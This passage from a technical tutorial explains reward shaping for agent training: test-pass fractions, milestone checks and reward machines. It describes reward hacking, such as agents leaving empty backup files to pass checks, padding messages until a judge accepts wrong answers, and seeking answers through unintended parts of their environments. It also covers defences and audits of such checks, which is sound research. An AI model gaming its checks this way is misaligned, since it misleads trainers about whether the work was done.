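In the migration example, suppose the owner wants to keep the backup. The schema, the service and the backup are conditions, permission is an event, and each has a weight of 1/4. With γ = 1, an agent that asks for permission, makes the backup, migrates the schema and starts the service gets 1/4 for each step. If it then deletes the backup, it loses 1/4, and asking for permission again changes nothing. The agent ends at Φ = 3/4. If the trainer wants policy invariance, it subtracts this 3/4 on the last turn.

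*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which trains web agents in synthetic environments, mixes milestones in this way. Its potential is a weighted sum of conditions, such as whether the agent has visited required pages, created the right records and set their attributes correctly. Page visits are events, but the environment exposes session variables as well as database records, so its state can include a record of past visits. The reward also penalizes each step and each action that the environment rejects. These penalties are not potential differences, so they can change which policy is best.

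The combined potential tracks whether the agent asked for permission, but not when. An agent that asks after switching off the service therefore still gets 1/4. Rewarding the right order requires a reward machine.

The verifier also has to check every requirement that matters to the owner so that each one affects the outcome reward, even if the potential includes it. In the running example, the verifier compares only the migrated data, so it accepts a migration without permission or a backup. If the trainer subtracts the final potential, the agent has no lasting reason to ask for permission.

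## Can the fraction of tests passed serve as a potential?

Trainers of coding agents rarely have to write their own state checks, because most software repositories come with a test suite, which runs the code and compares its results with the expected ones. The fraction of tests that pass depends only on the current state of the workspace, so it can serve as a potential, and the results about potential differences apply to it. Whether it helps an agent learn depends on which tests the trainer counts and how well the fraction passed tracks the remaining work.

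### Tests to repair and tests to preserve

A repository task usually starts from a reported bug or a missing feature. Its fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Its pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. The agent solves the task only if every test of both kinds passes at the end.

Suppose a task has 8 fail-to-pass and 92 pass-to-pass tests. The raw fraction of passing tests is 0.92 before the agent does anything, and a complete repair raises it by 0.08, to 1. If the agent moves a file that other files import and Python can no longer load the package, no test can run and the fraction drops to 0. Correcting the import may take one line, but the error changes the potential 11.5 times as much as the complete repair does.

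If the trainer subtracts the final potential, these proportions don't affect which policy is best, but they make credit noisier. Suppose 10% of rollouts succeed, whatever the agent does on its first turn. Return-to-go then gives that turn a credit of 0.08 after a success and −0.92 after a failure. The mean squared credit is 0.76, compared with 0.10 without shaping.

If the trainer keeps the final potential, the raw fraction can also rank failed attempts badly. The simplest correction is to count only the tests that fail at the start, as Ma and colleagues do in *ProCredit*. With f for the number of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, the potential is

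Φ = f/8

It starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the repair is complete, but it ignores damage to the rest of the repository. A second version charges for broken tests separately. With b for the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail, it is

Φ = f/8 − κ · b/92

where κ sets the size of the charge. The table shows the GRPO advantages of four failed attempts under each potential, with κ = 1:

| Attempt | Repaired (f) | Broken (b) | Raw fraction | f/8 | f/8 − b/92 |
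|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | 0 | 0 | +0.59 | −0.82 | +0.04 |
| repairs most tests, breaks some | 6 | 10 | +0.49 | +1.63 | +1.10 |
| ends with an import error | 0 | 92 | −1.73 | −0.82 | −1.60 |
| repairs a little | 2 | 0 | +0.64 | 0.00 | +0.46 |

With the raw fraction, changing nothing scores higher than repairing six of the eight tests. With f/8, the attempt that left the package unusable scores the same as the one that changed nothing. Only the version with a separate penalty gives all four attempts different scores in a sensible order.

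At κ = 1, repairing one test raises Φ by 0.125 and breaking one lowers it by about 0.011, so an agent can break eleven tests to repair one and still increase Φ. A larger κ would discourage this by increasing the penalty for broken tests, but it would also penalize unfinished repairs more. Suppose the trainer keeps κ = 1 and adds 0.25Φ to an outcome reward of 1, and a failed attempt at the repair always ends with an import error. Attempting the repair then beats doing nothing only if its chance of success is above 17%. The raw fraction gives almost the same threshold, 18%.

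A penalty that rises quickly and then levels off avoids most of this problem. For example, the trainer could subtract 0.05 for each of the first five broken tests and nothing for any more. Repairing one test would then offset the penalty for at most two broken ones, an import error would subtract 0.25 instead of 1, and the threshold for attempting the repair would fall to about 5%. The penalty is still a function of the workspace, so its differences still telescope.

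*WEAVE* (2026), which builds benchmark and training tasks from the history of real code, also scores repair and damage separately. Its reward is a weighted sum of the fraction of functional tests passed, a score that accounts for dependencies between parts of the task, and a bonus for solving the whole task. It then subtracts a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. Each term has its own coefficient, so the number of old tests in a repository need not determine the reward for a repair.

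### Why the fraction is not a distance to the goal

A good potential rises as the remaining work shrinks. Even with sensible weights, a test fraction can fail to do this in several ways.

One bug can make many tests fail. If all eight tests fail because a function reads dates in the wrong order, swapping two arguments raises Φ from 0 to 1. The agent may have spent thirty turns finding that function while Φ stayed at 0. Hu and colleagues similarly object that test-pass rates capture only terminal outcomes.

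The last test can also be the hardest. For example, seven tests may cover ordinary dates while the eighth covers a change of time zone that the program's design can't represent. An agent at 7/8 may then have to rewrite most of its work, which would temporarily break the other seven tests.

Tests can also overlap. If five of the eight call the same broken function, repairing it is worth 5/8, however small the repair. A trainer can group tests that check the same behaviour and give each group equal weight, but someone has to decide which tests belong together.

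Some tests are flaky, meaning that they give different results on the same code, for example because they depend on timing or a network. If a test passes in one run out of ten, a current-state potential credits it 10% of the time, but a first-achievement bonus has a 99.8% chance of being awarded if the test runs after each of 60 turns. Flaky pass-to-pass tests cause false penalties. If each of the 92 fails by chance in 1% of runs, at least one fails in 60% of runs on undamaged code. A trainer can reduce these errors by running the suite several times on both the original repository and the reference solution, and discarding tests whose results vary between runs on the same code.

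*RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on competitive programming, tries to correct for easy tests by running the tests in order and squaring the fraction that pass before the first failure. The first tenth of the tests then adds 0.01 to the reward, and the last tenth adds 0.19. Squaring also makes risky attempts more attractive. A program certain to pass 0.6 of the tests would earn 0.36, while an even chance of passing 0.9 or 0.2 would earn 0.425 on average, although the average fraction is only 0.55. The reward depends on the order of the tests, so a program that fails the first test earns nothing even if it passes all the others.

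### Every turn or once at the end

Running a slow test suite after every turn can add hours to a rollout, but running it only at the end doesn't show which turn repaired a test. Because the rewards telescope, the trainer can skip measurements without changing their total. If it runs the suite at the start and after turns 20, 40 and 60, the three differences still add up to the final potential minus the starting one. Each reward then covers a block of twenty turns. This amounts to holding the potential at its last measured value until the next measurement. That value is fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so return-to-go credit remains unbiased.

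The two kinds of test also need different schedules. In the example, the eight fail-to-pass tests might take four seconds to run, while the other 92 might take two minutes. The trainer could run the eight after every turn, which adds four minutes to a 60-turn rollout, and run the full suite only when the agent commits its work. It should run all tests on a copy of the workspace, since they can leave files or database records behind.

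The fraction of tests passed, measured once, is also useful for evaluation, where sparse outcomes cause the same difficulty as in training. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares two policies on the DeepSWE benchmark by the fail-to-pass tests they pass, because neither solves any task.

### What happened when trainers rewarded the fraction

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, gave their terminal agents one reward at the end of each rollout:

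r = (tests passed / total tests) + 0.2 · [all tests passed]

The bracket is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A task is accepted only if no test passes before the agent acts and the reference solution passes every test. The fraction of tests passed therefore starts at 0, so the problem of 92 tests that pass from the start cannot arise.

With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, 86% of tasks gave useful variation between rollouts, compared with 49% for pass or fail. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 560 of the tasks solved 10.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, up from 3.1%. A much larger model went from 40% to 43%, a gain about as large as the stated uncertainty of 2.5 points. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, so they show that training on the tasks worked, but not that the test fraction worked better than a pass-or-fail reward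 would have.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran that comparison on programming problems. They trained three models for 768 steps with either reward and kept everything else the same. Besides GRPO they used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved with one attempt and with at least one of 16 attempts:

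| Model | Algorithm | One attempt, pass/fail | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, pass/fail | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Using the fraction of tests passed never gave a clear improvement, and with 16 attempts it was about two points worse in all four comparisons. With GRPO it sped up early training on the first model, but the lead disappeared. The early lead was weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may enlarge the advantages of partly correct programs when few fully correct ones exist. The same division cancels a shaping coefficient in all-fail groups.

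A lack of signal was not the cause, since 77.5% of the groups with any variation in reward contained at least three different rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program can pass most tests even though it needs a different algorithm, and a nearly correct program can fail most of them because of one small mistake. When no program in a group is fully correct, the updates from partly correct ones point in different directions and tend to cancel out.

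Giving harder tests more weight did not consistently beat a pass-or-fail reward, and neither did using the fraction for the first third of training before switching to pass or fail. But these experiments may understate the value of partial credit on long agent tasks. The first model, with either reward, solved about 77% of its training problems at least once, so groups with no success were probably less common than in long repository tasks. Each program is also a single output, whereas a repository agent can run tests, read the errors and continue from a partial repair.

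### Graded credit on the same trade-off curve

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained separate models on competitive-programming tasks, where a program has to give the right answer and run fast enough on large inputs. Each model had a pass-or-fail reward based on all tests below a different input size. The loosest reward used inputs of up to about 100 characters, and the strictest used every test.

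On hard problems, all of these models solved about the same share when graded on the full test suite. Models trained with looser rewards wrote more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, while those trained with stricter rewards produced more wrong answers. The results lay along a single trade-off curve between the two kinds of failure.

They then tested partial credit on a 32-billion-parameter model. In one version, a program earned 1/6 for passing all tests with inputs up to 100 characters, 2/6 for inputs up to 1,000, and so on up to 1 for passing every test. The other used a continuous scale based on the size of the smallest input the program failed on. Both gave a smoother reward during training, but neither improved the final share of problems solved. Both models ended up on the existing curve, with the continuous version slightly worse.

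Their explanation starts from the fact that the stepped reward is the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards R₁ to R₆. Suppose training maximises reward but penalises moving away from the starting policy π₀, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy then has a known form:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

With the penalty, the best policy for the averaged reward is the geometric mean of the six policies that are best for the separate rewards, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Partial credit therefore combines the policies that the separate rewards would produce. Zheng and colleagues present this as intuition because they trained without the penalty, and the formula does not prove that the result must stay on the curve.

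The same formula shows how weakly a test fraction separates almost finished work from finished work. Take β = 0.1 and two programs that are equally likely under the starting policy, one passing seven of eight tests and the other all eight. The best policy favours the complete program by these factors:

| Reward | Seven tests | Eight tests | Factor in favour of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraction | 0.875 | 1 | 3.5 |
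| squared fraction | 0.766 | 1 | 10 |
| fraction plus 0.2 for all tests | 0.875 | 1.2 | 26 |
| pass or fail | 0 | 1 | 22,000 |

Real training won't reproduce these numbers, but their order explains why trainers add a bonus for completing the task. Unless a partial reward rises sharply when the last test passes, the agent gains little by fixing that test.

Zheng and colleagues got some improvement by giving the model more information instead of a finer score. After a failed attempt, they prompted it with its own code and statistics on how the tests had failed, then also trained it on the repair. With this method, the 32-billion-parameter model without tools solved 62.6% of all benchmark problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.2% when it got extra attempts without that information. Gains in the other settings were smaller and less consistent.

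### Differences between successive patches

A trainer can also apply potential differences to complete repairs instead of to an agent's turns. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Satori-SWE*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model that reads a problem report and the relevant code, then writes a patch, a set of edits that should fix the problem. It then sees several of its earlier patches and writes new ones, for up to four further rounds. The reward for round t is the improvement in score:

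rₜ = R(x, yᵗ) − R(x, yᵗ⁻¹)

Here x is the problem report, yᵗ is the patch from round t and R is the potential. The general method allows R to come from unit tests, but in training R was the output of a separate model trained on about 57,000 labelled patches to tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

Over T rounds, the rewards add up to R(x, yᵀ) − R(x, y⁰). The final score in this sum is the outcome reward, so its presence does not break the invariance condition. With a zero terminal potential, the last round would give an outcome reward of R(x, yᵀ) and a shaping reward of −R(x, yᵀ⁻¹), which add up to the reward this scheme gives in that round. Maximising the sum therefore gives the same best policy as rewarding only the last patch.

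To save compute, Zeng and colleagues trained each round separately. The earlier patches are already in the prompt when the model starts writing, so their scores act as a baseline and don't change the average update. The reward they used also added the new patch's score a second time, as a bonus to stabilise training, and included terms for correct formatting. On average, the model was therefore learning to write a high-scoring patch given some earlier ones, and rewarding the difference in scores added no further incentive to improve.

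Zeng and colleagues also prove that scores never fall from one round to the next if the policy compares all possible patches and picks the one with the largest gain. Keeping the current patch is always an option and gains 0, so the largest gain cannot be negative. They also assume that from every patch there is a finite sequence of patches along which the potential never falls. The proof doesn't need this assumption, and any potential satisfies it, because the sequence can consist of the starting patch alone.

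The proposition implies little about a trained model, which samples patches and cannot search all of them. A policy that could search them all would reach the highest score in its first round. The proposition implies even less about an agent that edits a repository one turn at a time. To improve steadily, such an agent would at least need a path to the finished repair on which no turn lowers the potential. When the potential is the fraction of tests passed, there is often no such path. For example, renaming a widely used function breaks tests until the agent has updated every caller.

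The experiments do support improvement on average. The trained model's patches scored higher from round to round without help, while a version trained only on examples improved much less unless the scoring model selected its best patches. The final system solved 35.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub problems, with one attempt and 41.6% when it could choose among 50 patches. These comparisons measure the benefit of reinforcement learning as a whole, not the separate effect of the difference term.

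For that final choice, Zeng and colleagues discarded every patch that failed a regression test, ranked the rest by how many of five new tests they passed, and used the scoring model to pick among the best. Passing more new tests therefore could not make up for failing a regression test. This rule suits finished patches, but as a potential it would remove all credit whenever an agent temporarily broke a regression test.

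### When the tests are wrong

So far, a program that passes every test has counted as correct, but a test can reject correct work, for example by requiring a file name that the instructions never mention. Shen and colleagues found that their two acceptance checks often miss this fault, because the same model writes the reference solution and the tests, and both can depend on the same unstated convention. They had a second model audit the tasks that every rollout failed, and they removed the 94 tasks, about 2% of those audited, that it classified as having a design flaw. The true number of flawed tasks may be higher, because the audit skipped any task that at least one rollout solved, perhaps by guessing the convention.

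A test that checks for an unstated requirement does less harm under a fraction than under a pass-or-fail reward. If one of eight tests requires a file name that the task doesn't state, a correct solution that uses another name scores 0.875 under the fraction and 0 under pass or fail. The remaining gap matters in GRPO, which enlarges small differences within a group. If only one of four correct solutions happens to use the expected name, it gets the only positive advantage, so the model learns the file name instead of the task.

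Other suites pass work that should fail. Zheng and colleagues trained models on small inputs, where a slow program passes all the tests. In one problem, the program had to find the largest palindrome with up to 100,000 digits that is divisible by a given number. In the attempt they describe in detail, the model trained on the smallest inputs wrote a program that tried candidates one by one. The model saw its own test time out after 60 seconds and submitted the program anyway. All five of its attempts failed the full suite. Agents can also learn to exploit a test directly.

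SETA's two acceptance checks can miss a weak test suite. A test that only looks for an output file satisfies both, since it fails before the agent acts and passes with the reference solution, but it would also pass with an empty file. An additional check is to run deliberately wrong solutions and reject any suite that one of them passes.

Setting the final potential to zero prevents weak tests from changing the best policy only if the outcome reward doesn't depend on those tests. In many coding tasks, the same test suite supplies both the potential and the outcome reward. The outcome reward then has the same errors, which subtracting the final potential doesn't remove, so the best policy is still the one that passes the faulty tests. The trainer should therefore compute the outcome reward with a separate set of stricter, better-checked tests.

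## What happens when a check passes but the milestone was not achieved?

Weak test suites are one example of a problem that affects every kind of milestone reward. A trainer wants to reward a condition, such as having a usable backup, but can only reward the result of a program that checks for signs of it. If the check passes but the condition does not hold, the rollout gets a false-positive milestone. The harm depends on when the trainer gives the reward and whether the agent can learn to cause the error.

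### The condition and the check

In the database migration, simple checks can pass for the wrong reason:

| Intended condition | Simple check | Workspace that passes anyway | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup can restore the old data | The backup file exists | The backup command failed and left an empty file | Restore the file into a scratch database and compare the contents |
| The service works | A test page answers | The page answers with an error message | Request a known customer's record and compare it |
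| The new table holds the customer's data | A row with the customer's number exists | The row has the right number and a blank address | Compare every column with the old data |

An agent doesn't have to cheat to end up in any of these workspaces. Ordinary mistakes lead there too.

A check can also confirm everything the task asked for but miss an unrequested change. Programmers call the requested result the task's postcondition, and the requirement that everything else stay the same its frame condition. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested checks on both conditions in AppWorld and in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software. Abrich edited correct runs so that they left out work, entered a wrong value or made an unrequested change, then inspected the stored data separately to see what each edit had done.

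The verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other nine were correct because the field that the edit skipped already had the right value by default. However, the verifiers missed some unrequested changes. AppWorld's tests accepted a duplicate write, such as a second payment request to the same person, in all six tasks built from two of the 16 templates. WorkArena's form verifier, called once after submission, accepted all 36 runs that filled in an additional field. It relied on a record of such changes stored in the web page, and submitting the form usually erased that record.

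Three published training methods, including ProCredit, appear to train on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes three of these six. The duplicate request passes the same tests as the correct run, so by their formulas it earns the full reward. A potential based on those tests doesn't change when the agent sends the duplicate, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, agents repeated the payment call in 29 of the 249 runs that included one. All 29 failed, so no run there had yet passed undeservedly through this loophole. To fix the tests, Abrich added one assertion per template that counts the new records. The tests then rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

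### Errors that occur at random

Suppose first that a check's errors have nothing to do with what the agent has learned. Write the measured potential as the true potential plus an error:

Φ̂(s) = Φ(s) + e(s)

Without discounting, the shaping rewards of a rollout of T turns add up to

Φ̂(s_T) − Φ̂(s₀) = [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)] + e(s_T) − e(s₀)

An error in the middle of the rollout enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. For example, if the service check passes by mistake after turn 20 and correctly fails after turn 21, the agent gains 1/3 and then loses it. If the trainer measures the starting state once, the starting error e(s₀) is the same for every rollout. The agent can then influence the total error only through e(s_T), the error in the final state. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes that term as well.

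Errors in the middle of an episode still affect the credit for individual turns. With return-to-go, an error in state sₜ lowers the credit of the next action by e(sₜ). Like any baseline, this can add noise but no bias. If each turn gets only its own change in potential, the turn that triggers a false positive keeps its 1/3 credit, and some other turn is penalized instead.

A first-achievement bonus keeps the error, as it does with flaky tests. Take a milestone that the agent never reaches and a check that passes wrongly 2% of the time. The trainer runs it after each of 50 turns, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false credit is

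1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If the trainer uses a potential that depends on the current state and keeps its final value, only the last run of the check counts, so the chance of a false reward is 2%. If the milestone is worth 1/3, the average false reward is 0.21 under the one-time bonus and 0.007 under the potential. A trainer who prefers the bonus could give it only after the check passes on two turns in a row, which lowers the chance of a false reward from 64% to about 2%.

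A one-time bonus, however, handles false negatives better than the current-state potential does. If the check misses a real milestone 2% of the time, the agent will almost certainly still collect the bonus on a later turn, but under the potential it loses the credit in 2% of rollouts.

Errors can reasonably be treated as independent when a judge model scores the same workspace differently on each call, or when a check depends on timing. A deterministic program makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same workspace. If an empty backup file passes after turn 5, it will still pass after turn 50, so the error reaches the final state and doesn't cancel.

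### Errors that training finds

The 2% describes how the check performs on workspaces produced by one policy. Training changes the policy to favour whatever earned more reward, including behaviour that the check passed by mistake.

A wrongly passed check matters little if the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a verifier using J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) summarise the result that learning can succeed completely if J is positive and collapses if J is negative. They then tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact verifier into which they had planted faults.

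Random verifier errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same was true when the verifier consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. A pattern of accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. Two other tests accepted any answer that contained a chosen keyword. In one, the keyword was a polite opening that didn't disrupt the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off below the normal result. In the other, the keyword led the model to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to near zero.

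Collapse could happen even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training predicts it poorly. The outcome depends on whether the error is easy to trigger and whether triggering it interferes with the real task.

Suppose a migration agent has learned to leave an empty file where the backup should be, and the check, worth 1/3, accepts it. The payment rules then differ:

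| Payment rule | Reward for the empty file | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at every false-to-true change | 1/3 each time the file appears | Creating and deleting it repeatedly |
| First-achievement bonus, kept | 1/3 once | Creating it at any point, even if the agent deletes it later |
| Current-state potential, final value kept | 1/3 if it is there at the end | Leaving it in place |
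| Current-state potential, terminal potential zero | 0 in total | Nothing, if credit is the whole-rollout score or return-to-go; creating the file, if each turn gets only its own change |

The current-state potential loses the advantage it had with random errors, because the agent chooses the final state. Its remaining advantage is that the false condition has to last until the end, where a trainer can inspect it.

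When every attempt in a group fails the task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the effect of false milestone rewards worse. If three attempts produce only a real backup, and a fourth passes both the backup and service checks with an empty backup file and a service that returns an error page, the fourth gets the only positive advantage, however small the shaping coefficient.

If an agent passes a backup check by creating an empty file, a zero terminal potential removes the reward for that file, but only a verifier that checks the backup itself can discourage the agent from faking it.

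Natural errors in a check may do less damage than planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 100 generated tests per problem. After 400 steps with five seeds, the version trained on the weaker tests solved 0.20 percentage points fewer held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Wrong programs that passed the weaker tests earned a steady share of the reward throughout training, and they were the same kinds of wrong program that the untrained model already wrote.

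Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and reproduced the main measurements on other model families, so this is the best evidence against alarm. But the models were small, the runs were short, and each program was written in a single output. An agent with 60 turns and a shell can reach far more workspace states that a check's author never considered. Abrich cites a study of synthetic agent environments in which making half of the training verifiers too lenient reduced true capability by 7 points.

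### Cases from training and benchmarks

Agents have found such errors in practice. *Gaia2* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning experiments in which a judge model checked the content of the agent's messages. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on message style stopped this in later runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) relays DeepSeek's account of agents that looked for answers through unintended parts of their training environments. DeepSeek then restricted access to files and the network, and it stresses that such restrictions need continued monitoring as models improve.

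Audits suggest that exploitable checks are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave frontier models the descriptions of 1,968 terminal tasks and found that the models could pass 323, or 16%, without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 environments, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 exploiting runs, so they probably draw on the same collection and count the environments differently. The models were looking for ways around the tasks, so these figures don't show how often an agent in ordinary training would find one.

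A passing check appears to be less reliable evidence of a milestone on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build 30 large programs, from file parsers to operating-system kernels, against visible tests of single features, then runs hidden tests that use several features together. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grows with task complexity. Part of that gap may come from honest work that doesn't generalise rather than from gaming the tests, but a milestone based on the visible tests would reward both.

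Checks by a judge model need separate validation. In the web-agent study by Wang and colleagues, the share of subgoals a model marked complete ranked a successful run above a failed one 84% of the time, so it is a useful rough guide to progress but weak proof of success.

### Defences and the evidence for them

Hu and colleagues have the most thorough published procedure for admitting a progress score into training. They accept an environment only if it passes eight automatic gates. Two of these make sure that generated tasks differ and that the prompt and input files don't give away the answer. The other six test the grading:

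| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exploit resistance | 14 gaming strategies, such as empty output or copied input, all score 0 under both the verifier and the progress score |
| Progress validity | The potential lies between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rises to 1 along a reference solution and falls when work is undone |
| Role independence | The progress scorer, the verifier and the two solvers share no code |
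| Reward causality | Each part of the reward drops when someone damages the result it is meant to measure |
| Solver agreement | Two separately written solvers produce identical files |
| Metamorphic invariance | Harmless rewrites of a correct result keep the grade, and outdated results fail |

Computing the potential and the outcome reward in separate code keeps a mistake in the potential from affecting the outcome reward. The gate on damaged results catches a check that responds to the wrong thing, such as a backup check that still passes after someone empties the file.

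These gates are sensible, but nobody has measured how much they help, and Hu and colleagues did not train on environments that skipped them. In a related ablation, a language model wrote the verifier from the files visible to the agent, without access to the hidden answer. The model trained on those tasks reached a mean graded score of 0.24, but outcome-only training with the hidden answer reached 0.25, so the comparison shows little. The 14 probes are also a fixed list applied to the starting files. A policy that trains for days can find a strategy that is not on the list, or one that works only from a half-finished workspace.

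Their rule that a milestone earns no more than its weakest prerequisite also limits false credit. In their retail warehouse task, a plausible summary based on a wrong table of transactions earns nothing. Suppose three checks form a chain and each passes wrongly 2% of the time, independently. If the agent has achieved none of the three milestones, the last one earns false credit only when all three checks pass wrongly, which has a chance of 8 in a million. But missed results accumulate: if each check overlooks finished work 2% of the time, the last milestone loses its credit 5.9% of the time. The rule also fails when one trick passes every check in the chain.

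Hidden test suites make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to a check, since it can't read the grading code. They don't help with a condition nobody tests. Abrich's duplicate payment request never touches the verifier, so hiding or isolating the verifier wouldn't catch it.

Zhong and colleagues improve the checks themselves by repeating a loop in which one agent looks for ways to pass without doing the task and another repairs the verifier. On a benchmark of GPU programs, this cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits, which had been held out of the loop, from 62% to 0%. The repaired verifier must also still accept honest solutions, since a verifier can block every exploit by rejecting everything. One round of repair is seldom enough because, as *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* points out, a single task can have several unrelated exploits.

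### Making process rewards harmless

Another approach accepts that the checks will be wrong and removes the incentive to exploit them. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for process rewards, which score each line of a model's reasoning. They used a dataset of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 exam questions, with each line labeled +1 or −1. They added the reward for a correct final answer to the sum of the labels.

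A long answer full of plausible lines can outscore a short correct one under this total. Eight good lines and a wrong conclusion score 8, while three good lines and the right conclusion score 4. In the data, about 30% of the top-scoring answers to a question were wrong, and 45% of all answers were correct but scored below the top.

One of their remedies, Generalized Reward Matching, subtracts the answer's mean process reward F̄ from each line's reward:

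F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

The adjusted rewards add up to zero, so the two answers in the example now score 0 and 1. The other remedy, ADOPS, uses the known outcome to lower the process reward of wrong answers and raise that of correct ones until no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Under either method, every correct answer got the top score and no wrong answer did. With an earlier correction called DELTA, 13.5% of all answers were wrong but still got the top score.

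Forbes and colleagues analyzed stored answers and trained no model on the corrected rewards. They showed that the incentive to exploit process rewards exists and that their methods remove it. For the first method, the removal follows from the arithmetic. GRPO with one score per answer would learn nothing from the corrected process reward, as with any shaping total that cancels.

Return-to-go credits each line separately and leaves out the rewards of earlier lines, on the assumption that later lines can't affect them. Here later lines do affect those rewards through F̄, so using return-to-go would again push the model towards lines that raise the process reward. Both methods also take the outcome reward as correct.

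### Auditing a check before training

The following procedure combines these methods. The backup check from the migration serves as the example.

1. Write down the intended condition and what has to stay unchanged. For the backup, the file has to restore every row, and the live database must be the same before and after.
2. Build a slower reference check that shares no code with the fast one, such as a full restore into a scratch database. Prefer running code to asking a judge model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a test in which a judge recognised malicious software patches with only 55% accuracy.
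3. Run the fast check at every step of a correct solution. It should fail at the start and pass once the backup exists. Delete the backup, and it should fail again.
4. Edit the correct solution one change at a time: leave out a table, alter a value, repeat a write, change something unrelated. Then run the check on the correct result of a nearly identical task. AppWorld and WorkArena rejected all 118 of Abrich's runs of this last kind.
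5. Try the cheap tricks on the starting workspace and on a half-finished one, including an empty file, a copied input and an old backup under a new name.
6. Sample rollouts from the model before training and compare the two checks on their workspaces. Zhang did this with 16 programs per problem, and the result predicted well which problems would later pay for wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). To be fairly sure that a check accepts fewer than 2% of failed workspaces, the trainer needs about 150 of them without an error.
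7. Read the disagreements. The reference check can be wrong too: Zhang confirmed only 48% of the flagged programs as truly incorrect. Sort the real errors by cause and repair those that an agent could easily repeat, even if they are rare.
8. After each repair, rerun the correct solutions, including some that take a different route. Leave the milestone out of the potential if its check still accepts faked work or now rejects honest work.

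## How does a reward machine pay for milestones that depend on history?

Suppose the database owner adds a rule that the agent must make the backup before it changes the schema, so that the old data survives a failed migration. If the migration copies the data into new tables and leaves the old ones in place until a later cleanup, an agent that migrates first can still make the same backup afterwards. Its final workspace will then match that of an agent that followed the rule, except for timestamps, which an agent with a shell can change.

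A potential on the workspace can't separate these two agents, because it gives identical workspaces the same value. Giving a low value to a workspace with the new schema and no backup doesn't help, because the agent would recover that loss by making the backup later. A verifier that inspects only the final workspace can't separate them either. The reward has to depend on the order of events during the rollout, which a reward machine can record.

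### A machine for the backup rule

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes the events of each turn as input and outputs a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, revised the definition. A machine has these parts:

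- a finite set of machine states, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some terminal states that end the task
- a set of events, each of which is true or false on a given turn
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current state u and the set σ of events that are true
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for the turn

A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) determines which events are true when action a changes the workspace from s to s′. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version, in which the reward is a plain number, a simple reward machine. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function of s, a and s′, which would also let a trainer penalize every tool call.

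The backup rule needs three events. As before, A means that a backup of the old data exists after the turn, and B means that the database has the new schema after the turn. D means that the agent submitted on this turn and the verifier accepted the work.

| Machine state | Meaning | Events on the turn | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | old schema, no backup | A without B | u₁ | 0 |
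| u₀ | | B | u₃ | 0 |
| u₁ | old schema, backup exists | B | u₂ | 0 |
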